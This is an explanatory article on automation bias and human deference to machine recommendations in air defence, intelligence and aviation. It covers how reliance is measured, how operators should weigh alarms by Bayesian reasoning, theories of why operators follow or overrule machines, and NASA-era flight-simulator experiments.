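# Human Deference to Machine Recommendations in Military and Intelligence Decisions

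## What deference to a machine is and how it is measured

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use software that identifies objects on radar, proposes targets and predicts what an adversary will do. When a person still makes the decision, the result depends on the quality of the software's output and on how the person uses it. Deference to a machine is the weight a person gives to that output, up to adopting it without question. Researchers have measured it since at least the early 1990s, in cockpits, in hospitals and, more recently, in online experiments with AI models.

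Suppose an air-defence officer has about a minute to decide whether to fire on an approaching aircraft. His software has labelled it hostile and recommends engaging it. The aircraft has not answered the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft, but that equipment sometimes fails, and the height and speed on the radar display would suit a friendly jet on its way home. The officer can fire, hold fire, or spend part of the minute looking for more evidence. This case is hypothetical, but operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system are in much the same position when they run it in semi-automatic mode. In that mode, the software identifies and ranks the threats and a person engages them by hand, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

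### The vocabulary

The officer's software is a *decision-support system*, which gives a person information, a prediction or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. If a person must approve the output before it takes effect, the arrangement has a *human in the loop*. An *override* is a decision that differs from the recommendation, so the officer who holds fire has overridden the machine, whether or not he is right.

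*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking other information. An officer who shoots down a friendly jet because the software mislabeled it makes a *commission error*, which means acting on a machine's wrong advice. An officer who does nothing about an incoming missile because the software raised no alert makes an *omission error*. *Automation complacency* means monitoring a machine too little because it has seemed reliable. In their review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that this happens in work where several tasks compete for the operator's attention.

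A wrong decision that matches a wrong recommendation counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within the person's reach. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes this condition from the earlier psychological literature. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be biased if his instruments visibly disagree with it, but is merely unlucky if nothing contradicts it. The paper also distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the bias. Suppose an officer must decide whether to fire on an aircraft that a machine has labelled hostile. In the weak form, he never looks at the aircraft's height and speed. In the strong form, he looks, sees that they conflict with the label, and fires anyway because he trusts the label more. The weak form resembles negligence, and a prompt to check might cure it, but the prompt would not cure the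 strong form.

The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice even when the evidence favours following it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term, which later writers have often stretched into a claim that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the original experiments showed something narrower, that people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it err. In the control conditions, participants chose the algorithm's judgement more often than their own or another person's.

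*Calibrated reliance* lies between the two failings and means following a machine where it is likely to be right and overruling it where it is likely to be wrong. Most researchers write "appropriate reliance" instead, and *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) warns that the literature has never defined that term well. One common definition is agreeing with the machine when it is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect. Meeting that standard requires already knowing the answer, but the officer at the console can only judge how likely the machine's label is to be correct. He may judge that well and still shoot down the wrong aircraft.

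### From first answer to final answer

Many experiments use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. When the decision has a fixed set of options, researchers measure three rates. The *agreement rate* is the share of final decisions that match the recommendation, and the *override rate* is the share that do not. The *switching rate* is the share of trials in which the final answer differs from the first.

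The switching rate needs careful reading because its denominator varies. Suppose an analyst classifies 100 vehicles, and his first answer differs from the software's in 30 cases. He switches to the software's answer in 12 of those and leaves all his other answers unchanged. As a share of all trials, his switching rate is 12%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) counts only the trials that began in disagreement, which gives a rate of 40%. The analyst's agreement rate is 82%, but in 70 of those 82 cases his first answer already matched the software's.

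For numerical estimates the usual measure is the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance between first estimate and advice that the person travels:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The weight a person gives to advice is the fraction of the distance they move from their first estimate toward the advice. If an analyst first estimates that a depot holds 30 vehicles, sees a machine estimate of 70 and settles on 40, the weight is 10 divided by 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and 1 means he adopted it fully. According to Logg and colleagues, someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally average the two opinions, a weight of 0.5, but in practice people move only 30 to 35% of the way. Because people discount advice from everyone, the low weight they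 give a machine's advice may not reflect their view of machines. A more useful test is to give people identical advice and vary only whether it is attributed to a machine or to people. In one such test, Logg and colleagues found a weight of 0.45 for advice from "an algorithm" and 0.30 for the same number from other people.

The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are close, a small revision can produce a very large weight. For example, a first estimate of 30, advice of 32 and a final answer of 40 give a weight of 5. Researchers therefore trim the data. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, drops every trial in which the advice lies within five units of the first estimate and limits the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. This hides aversion, because a person who reacts to advice by moving away from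 it gets a negative weight, which trimming changes to 0, the same weight as for someone who ignored the advice.

The weight also does not measure whether the move made the estimate more accurate. If the depot held 35 vehicles, the analyst who went from 30 to 40 was off by five both before and after, and would have been off by 35 if he had adopted the advice fully.

### One hundred cases

The difference between following a machine often and following it when it is right also arises in yes-or-no decisions. In this example, the machine is right in 80 of 100 decisions. Operator A follows 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Operator B also follows 76 of the right ones but only 4 of the wrong ones. Operator C pays no attention to the cases and follows the machine at random four times in five. The last column shows the average result for Operator C.

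| Recommendation | Operator | Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (80 cases) | follows | correct decision | 76 | 76 | 64 |
| Right (80 cases) | overrules | needless override | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong (20 cases) | follows | wrong decision | 14 | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong (20 cases) | overrules | correct override | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| | | **Correct decisions** | **82** | **92** | **68** |
| | | **Rate of following** | **90%** | **80%** | **80%** |

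The machine alone would score 80. B and C follow its recommendations equally often, but B scores 12 decisions higher than the machine and C scores 12 lower. A follows the machine more often than either and scores between them. An inspector who knew only that a targeting team approves 80% of the software's recommendations could not tell whether the team was making the decisions a great deal better or making them worse.

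Omission errors also fit in the table if the system's silence counts as a recommendation to do nothing. An officer who fails to act because no alert came has then followed a wrong recommendation. Counting omission and commission errors separately is still useful, because only an alert gives the operator something to check.

Each kind of error should be divided by the number of cases in which it could occur. The machine is right in 80 of the 100 cases and wrong in 20. B overrides four correct recommendations and follows four wrong ones, and so rejects 5% of the good advice and accepts 20% of the bad. A follows 14 of the wrong recommendations, or 70%. Dividing those 14 mistakes by all 100 cases gives only 14%, mostly because the machine is rarely wrong. This problem grows as the machine improves. If software is right 98 times in 100, an operator who approves everything will score 98, and nobody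 will notice from the score that he catches none of its mistakes.

Published studies do not all use the same denominator when they measure over-reliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, computes one rate over the cases where following the advice would have helped and another over the cases where it would have hurt. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review, lists a formula that instead divides the cases of over-reliance by all decisions in which the person and the machine initially disagreed. With that formula, a more accurate machine lowers the measured over-reliance even if people remain just as ready to accept its errors, so two studies that both report "over-reliance" may have measured different things.

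Separate rates can show that people got no better at catching a machine's errors even though their overall score for appropriate reliance rose. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to a machine's advice raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected the machine in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

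### What the four outcomes leave out

A's 76 correct agreements may include many cases that A would have decided correctly alone. To know whether the machine changed A's decisions, a researcher needs the answers A gave before seeing its recommendations. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes cases in which the person and the machine agreed from the start, because the person may have relied on the machine or reached the same view independently. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review collected a first answer, and that 20 of the 22 used crowd workers, which limits how well the results apply to trained officers.

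Asking operators for their own answer before showing them the machine's also changes the task. At many consoles the label is on the screen before the operator has formed a view, and an operator who has already committed to an answer may want to defend it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes that a person makes a prediction and then consults the machine's. The framework therefore doesn't cover an officer who never forms a view, which is perhaps the most worrying case in military use.

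Researchers can also isolate a machine's influence by comparing its users with a group that works without it. People make mistakes unaided, so without this comparison, every mistake that matched the machine's advice would seem to be caused by that advice. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%, compared with participants who had no alerts.

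When people's first answers are available, the framework of Guo and colleagues can separate two faults that a count of errors combines, which are following the machine too often or too rarely and following it in the wrong cases. The framework defines reliance as the probability that a person adopts the machine's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. Suppose the ideal decision-maker would get 90 of 100 cases right, but only 87 if forced to side with the machine as often as the real officer does, and the officer gets 82. Three of the officer's eight lost decisions then come from following too often or too rarely, and five from following in the wrong cases. Telling the officer how accurate the machine is might recover the three, but recovering the other five would take better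 evidence or more effort in weighing it.

Guo and colleagues measure these losses in payoffs, whereas the tallies of A, B and C weight all mistakes equally. This difference matters a good deal for military decisions. If firing on a friendly aircraft is far worse than letting a doubtful one pass, an operator who makes fewer correct decisions could still be the better operator.

### Bias and obedience

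An operator may also follow a wrong recommendation because he was ordered or trained to accept the machine's output. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, a US Navy air-defence system with very similar automated functions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the training favoured "rote drills" over judgement. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a radar track, and warned them in a 1991 training manual that the identification equipment might be malfunctioning. A sailor moved from Aegis to Patriot would probably follow recommendations more often, even if his trust in machines had not changed.

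Scholars disagree about whether deference that an organisation builds in through doctrine and training counts as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues say it does, while Jovchevski and colleagues use the term more strictly. They discuss Lavender, software that the Israel Defense Forces used to produce lists of potential targets in Gaza, and evidence that analysts sometimes spent only seconds on each name. They argue that if the analysts had no reasonable chance to check the names, the resulting killings should be attributed to wrongful use or misuse of the software rather than to automation bias.

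The stricter usage helps identify the right remedy. Better displays or training may help an officer who trusts a label too much, but an officer who is obeying a rule needs a different rule. The same distinction applies to overrides, since a standing order to hold fire without a second source will produce overrides that have nothing to do with algorithm aversion. Trust and obedience are not fully separate, however, because years of drill can create the trust that psychologists then measure in the individual. In some of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, so the automatic default cannot by itself explain what the operators did. To explain such a case, an investigator would need to know, in addition to the log of approvals, what the rules required, how much time the operator had, and whether he looked at anything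 besides the label.

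## Theories of why people follow or overrule a machine

An officer may act on a wrong label from software because he never looked at the other evidence, or because he expects more trouble for overruling the software than for following it. Since the 1990s researchers have proposed several such explanations, and each implies a different way to change what people do. Most of them describe a departure from careful reasoning, so it helps to start with what careful reasoning would recommend.

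### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods, and attacks occur in one period in 100,000. Ten million periods will contain 100 attacks, and the system will detect 99 of them. It will also give 99,999 false alarms in the 9,999,900 quiet periods. Only 99 of the 100,098 alarms, or about 0.1%, are real. An officer who assumes that 99% of alarms from a "99% accurate" system are real overestimates the chance that an alarm signals an attack by a factor of about a thousand.

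Bayes' rule gives the same answer in the form of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})}{P(\text{no attack}\mid\text{alarm})}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})}\times\frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no attack})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds of an attack before the alarm sounded, here 1 to 99,999. The other fraction is the strength of the evidence, 0.99 divided by 0.01, or 99. An alarm from this system multiplies the odds of an attack by 99, whatever they were before. If a second sensor of the same quality also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds are multiplied by 99 again.

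| Attacks occur in | Chance of attack after one alarm | Chance of attack after two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period in 100,000 | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1 period in 1,000 | 9.0% | 90.8% |
| 1 period in 100 | 50.0% | 99.0% |

If the second sensor stays silent, its silence divides the odds by 99, and the officer is back where he started.

A person's prior belief about the threat matters as much as the machine does. An officer who thinks war is close should react more strongly to the same alarm than a colleague who thinks it is remote, and an observer could mistake the colleague's doubt for algorithm aversion. Nobody can look up the correct probability of an attack, and the officers who received false nuclear alarms during the Cold War had no table of past surprise attacks to consult.

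The last column of the table also depends heavily on the two sensors being independent. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, such as a reflection, two alarms mean an attack only 0.9% of the time. A researcher told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people fail to allow for a similar correlation between their own information and an AI's. An analyst who reaches the same answer as the software from the same satellite image may therefore count one piece of evidence twice.

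A 0.1% chance of attack may still justify a response. The odds against an attack are about 1,010 to 1, so responding makes sense if missing a real attack would be more than about a thousand times as bad as responding to a false one. Waking a second officer easily meets that condition, but launching missiles does not, because a nuclear strike on a country that has not attacked is itself a catastrophe.

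### Why people stop checking

The psychologists Mosier and Skitka proposed in 1996 that people use an automated aid as a mental shortcut, in place of gathering and weighing the evidence themselves. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka said in an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Reading several instruments and combining them takes effort. The machine's output is prominent, already interpreted and usually right, so the operator treats it as sufficient and stops searching. Even an officer who reasons well can then miss what a second sensor shows, because he never consults it.

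Another possible explanation for commission errors is that people see the contrary evidence but discount it because it doesn't come from the computer. An experimenter can distinguish this from a failure to look by putting all the evidence in front of the operator. The error should disappear if the operator had merely failed to look, and persist if he discounts other sources.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft with two engines. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student made 18 choices, knowing each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were and whether the nearest airport was close or far away. Skitka scored each choice as +1 for the computer or −1 for the gauges, and the average was 0.01, almost an even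 split. Most students went with whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer.

This supports the idea that people fail to look. Both sources in the scenario recommended action, so it cannot test the simpler idea that people follow machines because they would rather act than wait. A written scenario also lacks the time pressure and competing work of a real cockpit, which could make an operator discount evidence that he would weigh properly at a desk. The average also hides a split between one cluster of students who leaned towards the computer and another who leaned towards the gauges.

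In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain deference mainly by how operators divide their attention. An operator with several jobs attends to whatever seems to need it most, so he gives the least attention to a machine that has worked well. The longer nothing goes wrong, the more this choice seems justified, and he looks at the raw data less and less. He may even look at a gauge without taking in the reading, in which case eye tracking would wrongly suggest that he had checked it.

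Researchers can separate this theory from the mental-shortcut theory by removing the operator's other tasks. If competing tasks draw attention from the machine, an operator with nothing else to do should catch most of its failures. If he follows the machine to save himself the effort of thinking, he should keep following it even when he has time to spare. The two theories may also explain different errors. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, therefore compared wrong advice with missing advice, each after a run of correct performance. They linked wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency.

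Both theories imply that a more accurate machine can cause more commission errors, because the operator has less reason to check it. Suppose a check takes the operator 1 unit of effort and catches four in five wrong recommendations, and following a wrong recommendation is as bad for him as spending 50 units. If the machine is wrong 3% of the time, a check saves him 0.03 × 0.8 × 50 = 1.2 units on average, so he checks, and 6 wrong recommendations per 1,000 decisions get past him. If an upgrade lowers the machine's error rate to 2%, a check saves only 0.8 units, so he stops checking, and 20 wrong recommendations per 1,000 get past him, more than three times as many as before.

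The operator in this example is rational. His average loss per decision, including effort, has fallen from 1.3 units to 1.0. His choice becomes a problem when somebody else bears most of the loss. If following a wrong recommendation kills people and so causes a loss of 5,000 units, checking is worthwhile until the machine errs less than once in 4,000 decisions. But an operator who feels only a hundredth of that loss will still stop checking when the machine is upgraded.

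Experience can also mislead the person checking a machine's outputs. If the machine errs once in 1,000 outputs, someone who checks 200 of them has an 82% chance of finding no errors. If he finds none, he may reasonably feel that all 200 checks were a waste of time.

### Trust, and what an error does to it

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See argued that users base their trust in a machine on its record, their understanding of how it works, and what they think its designers meant it to do, and that this trust guides how much they rely on it. Users who trust a machine more than its performance deserves will rely on it too much, while those who trust it too little will leave a useful machine unused. Parasuraman and Riley had named these errors "misuse" and "disuse" in 1997. Lee and See also point to evidence that people respond to computers socially, much as they respond to human colleagues.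 A machine could therefore gain more trust through its manner than its record supports.

This theory predicts that people's reliance on a machine will follow their beliefs about its reliability, so correcting those beliefs should correct their behaviour. A result from Skitka fits the prediction poorly. Students in a simulated flying task had an aid that gave correct directives 94% of the time, but they estimated afterwards that it had been right about 82% of the time. People who underrate an aid should rely on it too little. Yet these students followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong directives they received, although they knew that the instruments contradicting the aid were always accurate. People taking a shortcut might well behave this way, because even an aid they believe to be right 82% of the time saves them the trouble of checking the instruments.

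Trust, as Lee and See define it, can fall after any failure by a machine or a colleague. Dietvorst and colleagues made the narrower claim that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. To test this claim, an experimenter has to show people identical errors from a person and a machine.

It is reasonable to lose some confidence in a machine after it makes an error, and to lose more if its record is short. A first error after nine correct outputs lowers the observed success rate from 100% to 90%, while one after 999 correct outputs lowers it only to 99.9%. An officer who abandons a machine after one mistake may be averse to algorithms, or may have seen little of its work.

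Logg and colleagues found that people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm, but their participants had not seen the algorithm fail. This could be consistent with the finding that people reject algorithms after seeing them fail, if people start with high expectations of machines and lose them quickly. The timing of a mistake would then matter. A crew might overrule a new system for months if it made its one mistake in the first week, but carry on as before if it made the same mistake in the tenth month.

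Logg and colleagues also found that this appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and that experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did. This suggests that some apparent aversion to machines is confidence in one's own judgment. Knowledge of AI probably matters too, and later aircraft identification experiments found a curved relationship between that knowledge and reliance.

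### Who answers for the decision

Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2006 that decision-support systems can act as a "moral buffer". An operator who sees targets as symbols on a screen, with a recommended action beside them, is distanced from the consequences. The operator may start to see the decision as the machine's, feel less responsible for it, and question it less. If this is right, telling operators that they will personally have to justify their decisions should make them check the machine's recommendations more, even if their opinion of the machine stays the same.

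Elish, an anthropologist, studied responsibility after accidents and found that it shifted from the machine to the operator. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who take the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Her theory concerns how institutions assign blame. It does not directly predict what operators will do before an accident, but they can see what happened to their predecessors and act accordingly.

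One theory is that people follow or overrule a machine depending on which mistake they expect to be blamed for more. Suppose an officer expects three times as much blame for wrongly overruling the machine as for wrongly following it. To minimize his expected blame, he would follow any recommendation he thinks has more than a 25% chance of being right. He would therefore follow some advice he believes is probably wrong, even if he read the evidence correctly and didn't trust the machine too much. If the penalties were reversed, he would overrule advice he thought was 70% likely to be right. An experiment could show how much deference comes from expected blame by changing only the penalties and keeping the displays and the machine's record the same.

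Keeping a person responsible while taking away direct control is sometimes the safest arrangement. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on US Navy aircraft carriers. During a catapult launch, the flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy therefore instructs pilots to keep their hands off the control stick and monitor the launch. A pilot who grabbed the stick for fear of being blamed for doing nothing would make the launch more dangerous.

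### Checking less and overruling more

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that participants checked less when an AI model was confident, yet gave its predictions too little weight. People who stop checking a machine are therefore not necessarily giving its advice more weight.

The researchers asked 1,501 people in the United States each to judge whether 30 factual statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Each statement appeared with a probability that it was true, generated by GPT-4o, a leading AI model when the experiment began in 2024. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given an 80% probability were true, and they explained this to the participants. Each screen also had a link to a Google search, and participants earned money for correct answers.

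Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, and would have scored 73.3% by copying the AI. They improved on the AI when it put the probability at 50%, classifying 62% of those statements correctly. But when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it.

Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. Some of those statements may have been easier, but a second stage, which compared people who saw the AI's figure with people who did not, suggests that the figure itself had an effect. Seeing it cut the average time by 7.0 seconds when the AI's probability was above 75%, but by only 1.0 second when it was between 25% and 75%.

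The two habits can coexist because checking and weighing are separate steps. A participant who sees a probability of 90% may search briefly, find one line that seems to contradict the statement, and overrule the AI because of that line. A supervisor could interpret this behavior as deference to the machine, based on the short search time, or as aversion to it, based on the number of overrides.

The overrides came mostly from overconfidence. Of the statements that participants marked as definitely false, 29% were true. To separate overconfidence from too little trust in the AI, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined the AI's assessment with their own information. One version of the calculation expresses each source as odds and raises those odds to a power. A careful reasoner with independent sources would use a power of 1 for both. The estimated powers were about 0.8 for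 the AI and 1.6 for participants' own information.

Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI's evidence favours "true" by 4 to 1, and the person's own search favours "false" by 4 to 1. The two pieces of evidence should cancel out, but with these powers the person favours his own view by about 3 to 1. The researchers' main estimate is that correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting the neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

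An earlier study of professional radiologists, which Agarwal also worked on, found the reverse. The radiologists gave their own information a power of 0.87, close to the ideal, and the AI only 0.26. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is a guess based on two experiments. If it is right, feedback on their own mistakes might help officers who resemble the fact-checkers, while those who resemble the radiologists would need evidence about how well the machine performs.

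Making less effort hurt participants' accuracy less than weighing the information badly did. When the AI gave a probability below 25%, seeing it made participants' own information 2.7 percentage points less likely to give the right answer, but across all statements the difference was only 0.1 points. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leaving the rest to people raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9%. Also showing people the AI's probability in the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

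With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements by itself. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw the model's probabilities and made every decision.

That figure rests on the assumption that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024, and it gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake. It also depends on calibration, for which the researchers had a database of 41,969 statements with known answers. A missile-warning centre has no comparable database because it has seen very few attacks or none.

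## Flight simulator experiments with students, pilots and crews

In a flight simulator, unlike in a missile-warning centre, an experimenter can decide when the machine will be wrong. She therefore knows the correct response to every event and can count how many people gave it. Researchers working with NASA ran such experiments in the 1990s, first on students and then on professional pilots.

### Students with an unreliable aid

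Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best known of these experiments in 1999. They gave 80 students a simplified flying task on a desktop computer. Skitka describes the task in her report to NASA. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered a red zone. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 events required attention. Half the students had only the instruments, and the other half also had an aid that displayed a message about each event and the response it called for.

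The aid gave no message for six of the events and a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had warned the students that it could fail in both ways.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, the average of 3.92 out of six given earlier. Only one of the 39 students in that analysis resisted all six, and nine followed all six. The aid still raised the overall score, as the average numbers of correct responses show:

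| Events | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **All 100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

The 6.0 in the last column is the total minus the other two figures. Students without an aid saw no wrong instructions, so they could not make commission errors and seem to have received full credit.

Per 100 events, the aid added about 11 correct responses where it was right and lost about six where it failed. If students treated a worse aid the same way, its benefit would disappear once it failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%. That calculation counts all events equally, but in a real cockpit one missed fire could matter more than many missed map points. A machine that carried out the aid's instructions would have responded correctly to 88 events in 100, so having a person check them added less than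 one correct response.

Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions followed fewer wrong instructions, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka's commentary says the opposite, that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations she reports are with the students' estimates of how often the aid failed. Read correctly, these correlations give some support to Lee and See's theory of trust. Causation could also run the other way, since students who check the instructions against the gauges will discover more of the wrong ones. The students most likely to follow wrong instructions were those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task.

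The aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, or about once every five and a half minutes, which no airline would accept. Students who had caught one failure had good reason to look for another, so people may check a machine that fails once in several years even less than these students did. But the students were earning course credit and nobody would die if they pressed the wrong button, which gave them less reason to check than a pilot has. It's hard to say which of these distortions is larger, so we can't infer much from the 65% about the rate in any real cockpit. The gap between 41% and 3% is better evidence of the aid's effect, because both groups worked under the same artificial conditions and only one had the aid.

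Some of the commission errors may also have come from a preference for acting over not acting. The wrong instructions always called for an action, while the gauges usually implied that none was needed. Skitka examined this with two more written scenarios, in which only one of the two sources called for action. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. For half of them the computer recommended an emergency shutdown, and for the other half the gauges indicated one. The average score was 0.36 when the computer recommended the shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated it, on the same scale as in her two-engine scenario, where positive scores favour the computer. The students leaned towards shutting down the reactor almost equally in both cases.

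In the other scenario, 69 students imagined driving a car with a possible engine fault. They preferred to stop in a safe neighbourhood but showed no preference in a dangerous one. This suggests that the students may have valued caution more than action. Shutting down a reactor and stopping a faulty car in a safe place are both cautious choices. For an air-defence officer whose software recommends firing, however, the cautious choice may be to wait.

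### Pilots and the false engine fire

Students with two short practice runs might be unusually easy to mislead, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. According to Aviation Today, the pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the warning system displayed a false engine fire message. While preparing for the flights, the pilots had been reminded that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

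Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. By their own standard, they had made a commission error, and their answers undercut the possible defence that an unnecessary shutdown is less dangerous than an ignored fire.

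Their memories may explain part of the contradiction. Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot who believes he saw a second sign of fire will also believe that he checked. The false memory may have formed during the emergency, in which case he misread the instruments, or afterwards, as he tried to make sense of his actions. Either way, investigators should be wary of relying on an operator's own account of what he looked at before acting.

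The same caution applies to surveys. In *By the Book*, Bhana (2010) asked 276 US airline pilots how often they deliberately checked the mode of the automation after air traffic control changed their runway or otherwise made them reprogram the flight computer. Of these pilots, 54% said they did so 86 to 100% of the time, and another 25% said 61 to 85%. Their answers may well have been accurate, since reprogramming a computer is routine, unlike a fire warning. But the pilots in the simulator also described a stricter practice than they had followed, and researchers cannot detect such a discrepancy from a survey.

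Unlike the student experiment, the fire experiment had no comparison group working without the machine's message. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that made such a comparison, in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the fault automatically.

The pilots' error rates are not directly comparable with the students', because the tasks were so different, but within the pilot studies Mosier's group found that more experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. One possible reason is that they had watched the automation work correctly for longer, which would make omissions more likely under Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention. But experienced pilots are also older and may have learned to fly on a different generation of aircraft. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance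 did not help significantly, although those who already felt accountable checked more.

### A second pair of eyes

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether a second person also helps catch mistakes that begin with a machine. They used the same flying task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone on either measure.

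The pairs did surprisingly poorly. If one person follows 54% of wrong instructions, and a partner checks just as well but independently, both will be fooled only 29% of the time, so the pairs should have followed about 1.8 of the six wrong instructions. An experiment with 96 crews would very probably have detected an improvement that large, so the partners must have been checking less than they would have alone, missing the same things, or failing to act on what they noticed.

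All of these are plausible. Skitka cites earlier research in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone, apparently because each left the effort to the others. The simulator experiment kept the second student busy with 75 multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Only the first student could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a wrong instruction had to speak up before his partner acted on it. The result therefore applies to two people who share a screen and a general duty to monitor it. A crew in which the second person has to reach his own answer from separate instruments might do better.

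Warning students about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other. Students who learned about both kinds before the task, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. They missed just as many unannounced events, perhaps because catching those required watching every gauge all the time.

Mosier and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center, published in 2001. The pilots flew in crews of two and still made both kinds of error. Skitka notes, however, that the experiment had no comparison group of pilots flying alone. It therefore shows that a trained second pilot does not eliminate the errors, but not how many a second pilot prevents.

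### Reporting a condition or recommending an action

The aids in these experiments told people what to do. An aid can instead report the aircraft's condition and let the pilot work out the response. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of aid for in-flight icing. A pilot has little time to deal with ice during a landing approach, and the correct response depends on where the ice is. Ice on the tail can call for nearly the opposite control movements from ice on the wings, so a wrong diagnosis can make matters worse.

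Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a *status display*, which reported the icing condition, and nine had a *command display*, which recommended how to respond. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The loss from inaccurate information was particularly large with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

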